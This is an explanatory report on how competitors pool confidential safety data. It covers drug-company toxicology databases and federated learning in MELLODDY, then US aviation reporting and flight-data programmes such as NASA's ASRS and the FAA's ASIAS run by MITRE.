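The partners responded with "partial sharing". A company would release everything measured in the animals but withhold its own name, the compound's name, code, structure, target and laboratory screening results, and the disease the compound was meant to treat. Pognan and colleagues argue that such a record is still useful. Its untreated animals can add to knowledge of normal rats, and researchers can count how often a finding occurs in each species without knowing the drug. A company that finds a rare injury in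 the pool can use the custodian's records to ask the owner for more detail in confidence. Secrecy also matters less as a drug ages, and a custodian that already holds the study then only has to change the study's status.

The benzoic acid search would have failed with these records because it depended on structure and target. Companies also treat injuries as especially sensitive if they are rare or result from how the drug works. The pool therefore probably has the least data on the findings that other companies would most want to see.

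*A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* puts the final eTRANSAFE pool at over 10,000 studies. Pognan and colleagues had reported that 6,500 studies in the pool came from eTOX, so new contributions may have been fewer than the total suggests.

BioCelerate built a separate pool, DataCelerate, which opened in May 2018. BioCentury's *Transcending TransCelerate* lists the founding members as Boehringer Ingelheim, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk and Shionogi, and the group later announced that it had expanded. Only members of BioCelerate or TransCelerate can use DataCelerate. TransCelerate describes it as a hosted platform with automatic de-identification, and names no outside custodian comparable to Lhasa. *DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development* (Ross, 2018) identifies the project leader in 2018 as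 a Bristol-Myers Squibb executive.

BioCelerate said in a press release that nearly 80% of the studies were in SEND format, but TransCelerate's page on the initiative does not give the number of studies. This makes the pool hard to compare with the European ones.

DataCelerate hides each drug's identity but labels every study in its toxicology section with the drug's pharmacological class, which partial sharing removes. TransCelerate's *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb Leverage Data Sharing* describes how Shionogi researchers searched by that label for a target they were interested in and found two studies. The consortium presents this as a success in identifying damage to the adrenal glands. The account is the consortium's own, and two studies is a small number, but the search would have found none if the database had been entirely masked. *Data for: Cross study analyses of SEND data*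 shows that researchers have also published four of the donated studies, with the drugs identified only as "Compound A" and "Compound B".

### Sharing only the untreated animals

The eTRANSAFE partners found that almost every company was willing to share records of control animals without restriction. These animals never receive the drug, so their blood tests and tissue can't reveal its structure or target. Toxicologists compare treated animals with controls to see what the drug did. If enough old control records exist, a new study might use them as a *virtual control group* in place of some or all of its live controls.

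A follow-on project, VICT3R, is collecting the records. Its members are 20 drug and crop-science companies, according to Sanz, Matyjasiak and colleagues (2025) in *Transitional initiatives for advancing the phasing out of the use of animals*. Each donor must submit its data in SEND format and convert older studies itself. An honest broker holds the records. After curators correct errors, the donor checks that the corrected data still agree with its originals. In December 2025 the database held data on 101,029 animals from 6,444 studies, according to Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026) in *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*. About two-thirds of the studies used rats. Their analysis of rat data drew on ten companies, identified only as Company A to Company J.

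Virtual controls could reduce the animals in a study by at most 25% if the study has one control group and three dose groups of equal size. Sanz and colleagues cite an estimate that companies use at least 15,200 control animals a year in the tests that precede first human trials for FDA applications. Each company saves animals and money on its own studies, so it has a fairly direct incentive to contribute. But the pool avoids the problem of secrecy by leaving out information about hazards, so a company can't learn from it that a rival's similar drug damaged the liver.

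Old control records can also hide a drug's effect. If a drug raised the level of a salt in rats' blood from 4.0 to 4.4 units, but the stored control rats averaged 4.4 because their laboratory had used a different anaesthetic, the treated rats would look normal. *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups* examines this influence of anaesthesia on blood salts. Diet and gradual genetic change in the breeding colonies can have similar effects, so two studies can use identical SEND terms and still not be comparable.

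Toxicologists often deal with this by using only the last five years of records. Dammann and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a statistical search for the most recent lasting shift. The method divides a series of measurements into periods, each with its own average, and looks for the division that minimises

misfit within the periods + β × number of shifts.

With a small β, the method finds many shifts and leaves too few recent animals to use, while with a large one it may miss a real change. Standard values gave too many shifts because the formulas for them assume independent measurements, and rats in the same study resemble each other. An expert therefore chose a value that produced biologically plausible periods. Dammann and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement could introduce bias, since nobody knows when the true shifts occurred.

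Matching also shrinks the pool. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups*, published in September 2026, describes severe fragmentation caused by laboratories dissolving or suspending their drugs in different liquids, which the control animals also receive.

The VICT3R partners made their first request to the European Medicines Agency in 2024, for short studies that only help to choose doses for later animal tests. Errors in these studies pose less risk to patients, but the reduction in animal use is also modest. Sanz and colleagues present this as the first step towards using virtual controls in the longer studies that precede human trials.

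### Training one model on ten companies' data

A second way around the secrecy problem is to keep the information about drugs but leave it with the company that owns it. In the MELLODDY project, also under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, ten drug companies trained a shared prediction model while each kept control of its own records. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) say in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the companies treated these data as trade secrets and would not have given them to one another.

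The data came from laboratory tests on cells and proteins, not animals. The tests measured, for example, whether a compound blocks a given protein and at what concentration. The model predicts such results from a compound's structure, which helps chemists drop poor candidates before making or testing them.

Each company first used the same manual and software to turn its compounds into lists of structural features, and removed the names of its tests. The model has two layers. The first, the *trunk*, converts a compound's features *x* into a set of intermediate numbers, *h* = σ(*W*<sub>0</sub>*x*), where σ is a simple fixed function. The second, the *head*, converts those numbers into predicted results for one company's tests, *ŷ* = *W*<sub>n</sub>*h*. All ten companies train the trunk weights *W*<sub>0</sub> together, and each keeps its head weights *W*<sub>n</sub> private.

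In each training cycle, every company runs the current model on its own data and calculates how the trunk weights should change to reduce its errors. A central server adds up the ten proposed changes and sends back the updated trunk. After many cycles, every company has the same trunk and its own head, so it benefits from its rivals' chemical data without learning what they were testing for. This method is called *federated learning*.

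The proposed changes could leak secrets. Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who sees one company's changes can tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company's data include a particular compound. The project therefore used *secure aggregation*, which lets the server compute the total of the changes without seeing any one company's. One way to do this is for each pair of companies to agree on a random number that one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose the true changes from three companies are 4, −1 and 2. With the random numbers included, they might send 17, −4 and −8. These still add up to 5, but none of them reveals a company's true change.

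Even with this protection, a company can test the combined result and discover that somebody in the group has worked on a compound, though not who. If a member joins or leaves during training, comparing the totals before and after could reveal more. Adding random noise would give a mathematical guarantee, but it reduced accuracy too much. The analysis also assumes that members follow the rules while trying to learn what they can. Oldenhof and colleagues think this is reasonable because a company that corrupted the training would damage its own model.

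The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million compounds and 40,000 tests. Most were rough screening results used only to support the training. Oldenhof and colleagues put the main measurements at about 100 million. Testing every compound in every test would have produced some 840 billion results, so even the 2.6 billion cover only 0.3% of the possible combinations. Companies seldom use the same test procedures, and the private heads let them train together without agreeing on a vocabulary for their tests, which eTOX had to do.

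All ten companies reported better predictions, but *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a September 2026 review, calls the gains modest. It gives relative improvements of 4% for models that classify compounds as active or inactive and 2% for models that predict a quantity. These percentages are shares of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. A model that scored 0.70 out of 1 on its own would rise by 4% of the remaining 0.30, to about 0.71.

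A second measure, *conformal efficiency*, is the share of compounds for which a model can make a definite prediction at a chosen level of confidence. The review gives a median gain of 12%. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a scientist who took part in the project's earliest discussions, gives 5.5%, with a maximum of 9.7%. The figures may come from different stages of the work. According to the post, 5.5% of a million compounds is still 55,000, but most of the new predictions were of inactivity, and some readers may consider the improvement minor.

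*MELLODDY* reports much larger gains for tests of how the body handles a drug and for standard safety panels, which screen a compound against proteins known to cause side effects. This may be because firms buy similar safety tests from the same contract laboratories, so their results are more alike. The platform also let companies train a shared head for such tests. Adding more data kept helping, but by less each time. The paper appeared as a preprint before peer review, and each company measured the improvement on its own confidential data, so outsiders cannot check the results.

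Drug companies still use federated learning, but a competitor now runs one of the exchanges. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its prediction models through a platform called TuneLab and, in return, trains those models on their data, which stays with its owners. The article also describes FAITE, a pilot in which five companies, including Amgen, are testing federated learning on antibodies and other biological drugs. An Amgen executive told the magazine that companies generate such data under different conditions and in different formats, which limits how well models work across firms.

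## Confidential pilot reports and flight-recorder data inside airlines

Drug companies own the animal studies they pool, but airlines learn much of what they know about danger from employees who made mistakes. A pilot who admits a mistake may face a fine or lose the right to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can impose those penalties, but it also needs the information. Pilots had to be able to report mistakes safely before rival airlines could pool the reports.

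### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, bad weather diverted a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 from Washington National Airport to Dulles, west of the city. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 nautical miles out at 7,000 feet, and set no altitude limit. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. The chart gave 3,400 feet as the minimum for that area, but its side view, which the crew seems to have relied on, showed only the 1,800-foot minimum that applied close to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles short of Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

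Investigators from the NTSB, the federal board that examines US air accidents, learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and had landed safely. Their report does not name the airline, but the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a web page on the lessons of the crash, identifies it as United. In January 1974 United had begun a programme that let its pilots report safety problems anonymously, with a promise not to punish them. The United captain used it to explain that he had misread the clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too soon.

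Accounts differ on how far his warning travelled. The FAA's page describes United as keeping the event within its own reporting system, but also records that the airline contacted the Dulles control tower. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) says that the FAA was notified. According to the NTSB's fuller account, which reconciles the two, United spoke to the tower, saw no need to make formal recommendations to the FAA, and sent a notice to its own pilots. Some local FAA staff therefore knew, but pilots at other airlines did not.

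United's contact with the tower could have prevented the crash. Its representative understood that controllers would clear flights for this approach only when they were about 30 miles out. Flight 514 descended 5,200 feet in roughly 19 miles. If it had begun the same descent at 30 miles, it would have passed the mountain at about 5,600 feet. But six weeks later the controller cleared Flight 514 at 44 miles, and TWA's crew had no way of knowing that United's representative had expected clearances to come at about 30.

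The FAA's page suggests that wider distribution of United's findings might have avoided the accident. That is plausible, though the general danger was already known. TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970 that clearances without an altitude could be disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it six months later. United's report identified a specific place where a crew had nearly died. Even United underestimated the danger there, because the company pilots it asked to review the approach all read the chart correctly, so the error looked like one crew's mistake. A second report from another airline would have made that explanation harder to believe.

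Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers were not reporting unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. They asked the FAA to set up a system that gave immunity to people who reported them.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA tried to run such a system itself in the spring of 1975, and it failed. The law journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces the failure to an earlier FAA study of near collisions in the air. Pilots and others who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had manipulated or left out data and had not shared the results. Most aviation organisations therefore opposed the new programme. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

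The FAA then turned to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots and already employed researchers who studied human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the protection from penalties, and NASA collects and analyses the reports. Officials called NASA the "honest broker", the phrase that European drug companies later used for Lhasa.

According to Eisenbraun, in the early years a lawyer or pilot on NASA's staff first checked each report for crimes or accidents, but not for breaches of the flying rules. NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name attached, and copied them to the FAA. Staff also picked out urgent dangers for priority handling.

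An analyst then decided whether the account was complete and, if not, phoned the reporter. Analysts needed to call the reporter for about 16% of reports and got through roughly 70% of the time, so about one report in nine gained detail this way. The analyst then removed the strip bearing the reporter's name, which NASA returned to the reporter as proof of filing, and deleted anything else that might identify the person. NASA aimed to finish within 72 hours. It entered the anonymized version in a computer and destroyed the original after 45 days.

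NASA has to call the pilot before it removes the pilot's name from the report. If a similar report arrives three months later, NASA can't ask the first pilot whether the two events had the same cause.

The organisations that agreed to support the system also insisted that the database leave out the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft. This protected the companies as well as the pilots, but it could have hidden a fault that affected only one type of aircraft. The restriction on make and model does not seem to have lasted, at least for warnings, because by 1996 NASA was listing an alert about a failing autopilot part in the Boeing 747-100.

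### The fight over immunity

Under the 1976 terms, a report filed within five days protected everyone involved in the event from FAA discipline. A captain's report, for example, also covered the first officer and the controller. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could still act on evidence it had found independently.

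Supporters argued that pilots would be frank only if they could describe a colleague's actions without exposing the colleague, and that people unsure whether they had broken a rule would stay silent without immunity. The FAA objected that it could not enforce its rules properly when a single report shielded several people. In 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to end what he called "blanket immunity". Pilots' and operators' groups protested at once, and Bond compromised with them and the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA.

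Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the groups defending the waiver represented the people it protected and the FAA was defending its own powers. An advisory committee appointed by NASA reviewed the system that year and found the same split. Aviation groups could point to safety benefits, while the FAA's replies were largely negative.

The current terms are narrower. NASA lists the main conditions for avoiding a penalty: the breach must have been accidental, the reporter must have committed no other violation in the past five years, and the report must arrive within ten days of the event. According to an article in the trade magazine Rotor & Wing International, the FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension.

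Even the narrower waiver gives pilots a personal reason to file. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude and thinks a controller may have noticed gains some protection by reporting it. The waiver probably also skews the reports NASA receives towards mistakes that pilots expect someone else to have seen. Contributors to a drug company pool had no such incentive, since handing over an old study brought them no protection.

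The system averaged about 400 reports a month at first, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports depends on how many people choose to write as well as on how often things go wrong. The rise therefore does not mean that flying has become more dangerous, and accident risk cannot be calculated from the number of reports.

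NASA responds to a hazard mainly by alerting whichever body can fix it. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. It can't order anyone to act on an alert, but Eisenbraun credits one with getting a dangerously slick runway resurfaced. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Reports that the airline reads

NASA's staff cannot retrain a crew or rewrite an airline's procedures, and by the time a report reaches the database, they no longer know which airline it came from. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) addresses this by sending reports to the airline itself. ASAP resembles the scheme United started in 1974, except that the regulator takes part.

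*Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008), published in the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation's magazine *AeroSafety World*, describes how airlines usually handle confidential pilot reports. A pilot writes an account of what happened. An event review committee, which includes an FAA inspector, typically considers the reports each month, and the airline then corrects the problem. The reports go into a secure airline database and to NASA's system. By May 2008, 61 US airlines had such programmes for pilots, and some had extended them to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics.

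NASA's reporting system protects pilots mainly by keeping their identities from the FAA and their employers. In ASAP, an FAA inspector reviews the report, so pilots have to rely on promises about how the regulator and the airline will use it. This arrangement lets the committee investigate in more depth, but pilots may stop reporting if an airline disciplines a colleague over a report, or if they merely believe it did. Disputes between pilots and management that have nothing to do with safety can therefore weaken the programme.

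A fall in reports is therefore hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in a programme for charter operators, fewer than the year before. The foundation sees the decline as an encouraging sign that its members' corrections are working, but it also plans to watch for "reporting fatigue", which would lower the count too.

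### Checking recorder data against limits

Pilots can report only what they notice. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely copies data from the recorders on its aircraft and uses software to look for flights that went outside set limits. AeroSafety World counted 20 US airlines with such programmes in 2008, about a third as many as had an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP).

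An unstable approach is a common target. A pilot who is too fast or descending too steeply close to the ground has little time to correct the problem and may land hard or run off the end of the runway. Suppose an airline sets two limits for the last 1,000 feet before landing and checks three flights against them:

| | Limit | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed above target (knots) | 20 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
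| Fastest descent (feet per minute) | 1,000 | 750 | 1,250 | 1,020 |
| Limits exceeded | | none | both | one |

The software flags flights 2 and 3. Flight 3 was barely over the limit, possibly because of a gust, so the airline might count only descents that stay too steep for several seconds. This stricter test removes false alarms but can miss a short, real problem. A second airline that allowed 1,200 feet per minute would flag only flight 2, and would look safer than the first even if both flew identically. Airlines therefore need a common data standard before they can compare their rates.

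One flagged flight may be due only to a pilot's bad day, but a pattern at one airport can point to a problem there. If 1% of an airline's approaches are unstable overall, it should expect about 20 in 2,000 landings at any one airport. If it finds 60, the likely causes include the terrain, the published route and the instructions controllers give. The recorder shows how the aircraft moved but not why. A pilot's ASAP report might explain that the controller had kept the aircraft high until late in the approach, which forced a steep descent. With only the recorder data, a safety team might wrongly conclude that its pilots needed more training.

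### Limits on who can use the records

Flight recorders capture every flight, including those whose pilots would never have volunteered a report, so pilots had good reason to worry that an employer or the FAA would use the data to monitor them. According to AeroSafety World, the FAA, airlines and pilot unions spent about ten years on discussions and rule-making to develop legal protections before the FAA published its FOQA guidance in April 2004.

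The main safeguard is that the FAA receives summaries, such as the rate of unstable approaches across many flights, rather than records of individual flights. Airlines often present these summaries at quarterly briefings, where they explain trends and their plans to correct them without handing over any data. FOQA programmes are voluntary, but an airline with an FAA-approved programme must give the agency summary data under a federal regulation, Part 13.401.

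A separate regulation, Part 193, limits the FAA's public disclosure of safety information that companies volunteer to it. It does not stop victims' lawyers in a crash lawsuit from asking for the airline's own records. In its 2004 guidance, the FAA promised pilots and airlines anonymity only "as allowed by law".

Airlines can avoid some of the risk by not giving the records to the government. Jeff Mittelman of MITRE, the custodian of the programme that pools data across airlines, told Rosenkrans (2015), in *Peripheral Vision*, that freedom-of-information requests are not an issue because the FAA does not possess the data. The programme's rules forbid members to use the data to punish anyone, to compete or to support a lawsuit. However, those rules bind only the members, and Mittelman was helping to recruit new ones.

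By 2008 many US airlines could learn from their own pilots' reports and flight-recorder data, but according to AeroSafety World, none had previously had a robust way to compare its safety record with the rest of the industry's.

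## The ASIAS programme for pooling safety data across US airlines

The FAA and the airlines started ASIAS in October 2007 to make that comparison possible. It combines members' FOQA data and ASAP reports with government radar, weather and air traffic control records.

In August 2006, the year before ASIAS began, a Comair crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in the first fatal accident of that kind for 20 years. FAA analysts then searched 5.4 million records, mostly from NASA's reporting system and two government accident databases, and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. Jay Pardee, who ran the FAA's safety analysis office, told AeroSafety World that probably no single airline's database would have shown more than one.

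The government already held most of those records, so airline secrecy was not the main obstacle in this case. The analysts found the 116 events in ten days because they knew what to look for and had better text-search tools than a few months earlier.

### Questions sent to each airline's server

At first the airlines agreed to take part in ASIAS only if their flight data stayed on servers at their own data centres, according to an FAA report to Congress (2020). The FAA and NASA had already tried this arrangement in an earlier project. Nine airlines, including American, Delta, Southwest and United, began archiving data for that project in January 2006.

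An analyst would send a question to every server. Software there found the matching flights and returned only summary figures without names, over an encrypted one-way link to MITRE, the custodian. Suppose the analyst asked how many landings at a mountain airport had set off a terrain warning, and three airlines' servers replied:

| | Landings | Landings with a warning | Warnings per 1,000 landings |
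|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 3,000 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Airline B | 400 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Airline C | 6,600 | 36 | 5.5 |
| All three | 10,000 | 50 | 5.0 |

Airline B might dismiss its two warnings as chance, but the pooled data suggest a problem at the airport. The drug companies in MELLODDY similarly kept their records in-house.

The drawback is that the analyst sees only summary figures. To learn whether the 50 warnings came on windy days, the analyst would have to send out another query, and could not open the record of any of the 50 flights to see what had happened. The FAA says the arrangement made its analytical tools inefficient. As the airlines came to trust the programme, they agreed to move to a central system, which made them rely more on MITRE's good behaviour than when their records never left their own buildings.

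### Joining the records of a single flight

In 2015 the members agreed to let analysts combine different records of the same flight, which the programme calls fusion. Until then analysts had mostly studied each kind of data separately.

Different radars follow an aircraft as it departs, cruises and arrives, so data fusion starts with software joining their tracks into one path. Analysts can then attach the flight-recorder data, the pilot's and controller's reports, and the weather. If the radar shows an aircraft leaving its published departure route, for example, the recorder may show that the crew turned deliberately, and the weather data may show a storm ahead. But only the controller's report or a recording of the radio call would show whether the controller had approved the turn. Michael Basehore, who managed ASIAS for the FAA, described this gap to Rosenkrans (2013), in *Sharing the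 Wealth*, and said his team was researching how to add voice recordings. By 2020 the FAA listed voice data among the sources it could use.

The programme has to match these records without revealing whose flight they describe. The FAA says it encrypts and removes details such as the aircraft's tail number before joining the data. One common way to do this is to compute a code from the flight number and date with a secret key. Two records of the same flight then get the same code, but an analyst without the key can't work back to the flight number. Someone who knew a flight's exact time and path could still look it up on a public tracking website, so the programme also needs rules on what its analysts may do.

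According to ASIAS, merging data made possible a 2021 study of faults in the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. The FAA issued a safety alert to airlines on the subject the same year. Merging was slow, however. In 2020 analysts still did it largely by hand, and the FAA was planning a new system to automate it.

### Why MITRE holds the data and who directs it

The FAA wanted a neutral site that could protect the data from disclosure. MITRE already ran the agency's aviation research centre, so it had engineers who understood radar and air traffic data. ASIAS also cites MITRE's lack of commercial interest in the data. Each airline signs a memorandum of understanding with MITRE that sets out how MITRE may collect, store and use the airline's records. The airline still owns them, and other members cannot open them directly.

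MITRE is independent of the airlines but not of the regulator, because the FAA funds both the programme and MITRE's research centre. The airlines' protection therefore depends heavily on the agreements and on their say in what MITRE studies. Lhasa, the custodian for the European drug companies, was tied to the industry rather than the regulator.

For most of the programme's life, the ASIAS Executive Board oversaw the use of the data. The board brought together the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations. A team of specialists from the member organisations proposed studies, and the board approved every analysis and decided where to send the findings. In 2024 ASIAS became part of a wider body, the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which now has that oversight role.

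Because the board must approve each analysis, MITRE cannot investigate an airline on its own initiative or at a rival's request. It also means that requests to study different hazards compete for approval. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the FAA still had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

### What airlines, inspectors and investigators can see

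Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their figures with an industry average on a password-protected website. Paul Morell, then head of safety at US Airways, told Rosenkrans that he could see a problem at one airport and ask, "am I the only one that has that problem?"

In the earlier example, an airline had unstable approaches on 3% of its landings at one airport. If the average for all airlines there is also about 3%, the airport is the likely problem. If the average is 1%, the airline should look first at its own training and procedures.

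The airline sees the average but not its rivals' figures. The average hides those figures only if enough airlines contribute to it. If just two airlines served the airport, each could subtract its own flights from the total and work out the other's rate.

FAA inspectors, who oversee individual airlines, have less access to ASIAS data than the airlines do. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), only about 70 FAA accounts could open the confidential part of ASIAS, and most belonged to people who ran the programme or served on its committees. The auditors surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts, and 475 replied. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, 216 (74%) said that national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight. With that information, for example, an inspector whose airline was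 about to start flying to a new airport could have checked what other airlines had experienced there.

The inspectors were asking for trends, which can be shared without naming any airline. The FAA promised in 2009 to provide them by the end of 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. The 2021 audit found that inspectors still did not have them. The FAA agreed with the auditors' recommendations both times, but it also argued that ASIAS depends on airlines' willingness to volunteer sensitive data. Airlines might fear that an inspector who knew the national rate would look for the airlines that were raising it. The auditors did not test whether sharing trends would have discouraged airlines from taking part.

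Under a November 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request ASIAS data after an accident involving a US airline in the United States. In return, it shares related flight-recorder data from its own archive. A joint working group meets at MITRE, and the board decides whether the NTSB may publish any of the group's findings. If the board refuses, investigators can still use what they have learned to decide where to look next.

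Rosenkrans gives two hypothetical cases. If an aircraft ran off a runway after its crew was slow to deploy the spoilers, the panels that help it slow down, the NTSB could not use ASIAS data to compare that crew with the industry norm. If ice in the fuel system caused an aircraft to land short, the ASIAS board would probably let the NTSB publish a comparison with other airlines' experience, because it would concern a machine. The rule keeps pilots willing to contribute, but it also prevents the public from learning whether a crew's mistake was common.

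### Growth from a handful of airlines to 46

Accounts differ on how many airlines first joined ASIAS. ASIAS says that seven signed memoranda in 2007. McCollum's article for MITRE, *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, says that four initially agreed to share data when the programme was chartered that October. Both can be true if three more signed in the following weeks, and AeroSafety World reported that ASIAS had data from seven airlines by April 2008. The 2013 audit says that MITRE inherited 11 members in 2007. That figure may include airlines from the earlier FAA and NASA project that had not yet signed the new agreement, but none of the three accounts explains the difference.

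| Date | Member airlines | Flights with recorder data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4, 7 or 11 | under 1 million | McCollum, ASIAS, Inspector General; FAA for flights |
| 2013 | 44 | over 9 million | Inspector General |
| March 2020 | 45 | over 31 million | FAA |
| September 2020 | 41 | | Inspector General |
| About 2022 | 46 | | McCollum |

The fall to 41 in 2020 may reflect airline closures and mergers or a different way of counting. MITRE's count of 46 is the most recent. ASIAS has also expanded to include business jets, flight schools and helicopters, and by its own count has more than 220 operators of all kinds.

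MITRE's figure of over 99% of US airline operations includes all the flights these airlines operate, even those that supply no data. In 2013 members accounted for 95% of airline operations, but ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41%. Of the 44 members, 24 were sending recorder data, 12 were preparing to and eight had no FOQA programme. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it had too few mechanics to download the rest.

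MITRE judged the sample large enough to show industry trends. It was more concerned about airlines and aircraft that were missing altogether, including some small propeller types that each made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. A fault specific to one of those types would not have appeared in the recorder data. Airlines have since added much more data, but the FAA has not published an updated figure comparable with the 41%.

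Airlines sorted staff reports into inconsistent categories, so MITRE translates them into a common vocabulary, much as eTOX did with pathologists' terms. Because the reports are voluntary, like those sent to NASA, analysts use them to follow trends but not to calculate rates.

### How false terrain warnings led to new altitudes

ASIAS's first study, approved in December 2007, concerned warnings from terrain awareness and warning systems. These systems compare an aircraft's position and movement with a stored map of the ground, and warn the crew if a collision looks likely. Pilots in Northern California were reporting more warnings that seemed false or overcautious, and crews who hear many false warnings may react slowly to a real one.

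Flight-recorder data gave the location of each warning. The analysts took ground elevations from NASA's space shuttle mapping and US Geological Survey data, and the paths of arriving aircraft from FAA radar. They compared these with the minimum vectoring altitudes, the lowest heights at which controllers may steer aircraft by radar. These altitudes keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet above obstacles, or 2,000 feet in some areas.

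A crew can follow its controller's instructions and still set off a terrain warning. Suppose the minimum altitude is 1,000 feet above a ridge, and an aircraft 1,500 feet above the ridge is descending at 2,000 feet per minute. At that rate it would reach the height of the ridge in 45 seconds. The crew intends to level off after 15 seconds, at the minimum altitude, but the warning software can't account for this because its map does not include the minimum altitudes that controllers use.

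The radar tracks also showed that some of the warnings were genuine. At one airport on a single day, at least six arriving aircraft triggered warnings by dropping below a minimum altitude. Controllers had given some flights sharp turns or steep descents that left crews little room to level off. No airline could have found this from its own records, because doing so required the FAA's radar data and the controllers' procedures.

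The findings went to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry formed in the late 1990s. CAST studies the causes of accidents and agrees on voluntary remedies, which it calls safety enhancements. In 2009 it carried out a wider study of terrain warnings, using records from 1981 to 2008, and concluded that software updates already available from manufacturers could prevent most unwanted warnings.

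Some aircraft could not use the new software, so CAST also addressed the minimum altitudes that controllers use when directing aircraft. *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) sets out the plan CAST adopted on 6 August 2009. ASIAS would supply a tool for calculating the right minimum altitude for each area. The FAA's air traffic organisation would review the worst sites within 12 months and change the altitudes where necessary within 24. CAST estimated that the government would need the equivalent of two full-time staff for all of this work.

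CAST records every step as complete but does not say how many altitudes the FAA changed or how much warnings fell afterwards, so the evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis. The process was also slow, with the last changes due three years and eight months after the study was approved.

A later case, at Denver, took longer to resolve. Aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off collision alerts, and ASIAS describes the solution, adopted in 2022, as the end of a decade-long effort. Aircraft now approach one of the runways on a path angled 3 degrees from the old one, which adds about 320 feet of separation for each nautical mile back from the point where the two paths meet.

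### How much ASIAS contributed to safer flying

CAST set out in 1997 to cut the fatal accident rate in US commercial aviation by 80% within a decade, and in 2007 it reported a fall of 83%. This is its best-known result, but ASIAS cannot have contributed to it because the programme was only starting in 2007. The fall was also part of a longer trend. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) reports that US commercial aviation became more than 40 times safer over several decades.

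The effect of ASIAS since 2007 is hard to measure because fatal accidents had already become so rare. Suppose there would be one a year on average without the programme, and that the programme halves the risk. Over ten years, we would expect about five accidents instead of ten. But even if the programme did nothing, there would be five or fewer about 7% of the time. The accident count also can't separate the effect of ASIAS from the effects of better aircraft, training or air traffic control.

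The remedies that CAST adopted are a more direct measure. According to the 2013 audit, CAST had identified 76 remedies since 2007, five of them as a result of confidential ASIAS data. Pardee had already mentioned 70 in May 2008, so the 76 probably include older remedies, and ASIAS's share of the new ones was probably larger than five in 76. In its reply to the auditors, the FAA attributed 16 major safety initiatives to its work with CAST and the insight from ASIAS.

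The strongest argument for ASIAS is that it has prompted remedies before anyone was killed. In 2014 CAST adopted its first safety enhancements based entirely on ASIAS data, rather than on an earlier accident or incident. They dealt with aircraft straying from satellite-guided departure routes. Nobody can say how many accidents these changes prevented, but analysts could count the deviations before and after each change, which would be better evidence of their effect than the national accident rate.

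ASIAS has been less successful at predicting hazards that nobody has raised. In 2013 the FAA planned to complete the main predictive tools by 2018, but by 2021 it did not expect to integrate them fully until 2025. In 2019, when the first of the Boeing 737 MAX's two fatal crashes abroad had already happened, ASIAS studied the aircraft for uncommanded movements of the stabilizer, the tail surface that helps control pitch.

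### Exchanges outside the United States

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs its own data pool, the Flight Data eXchange. *Collaboration Platform for Trusted Data Brokerage in the Aviation Domain* describes it as an aggregated, de-identified database of events from flight recorders. Airlines from different countries can join it more easily than ASIAS because they can do so through their own association. But IATA does not control the radar and air traffic records that explained the California warnings.

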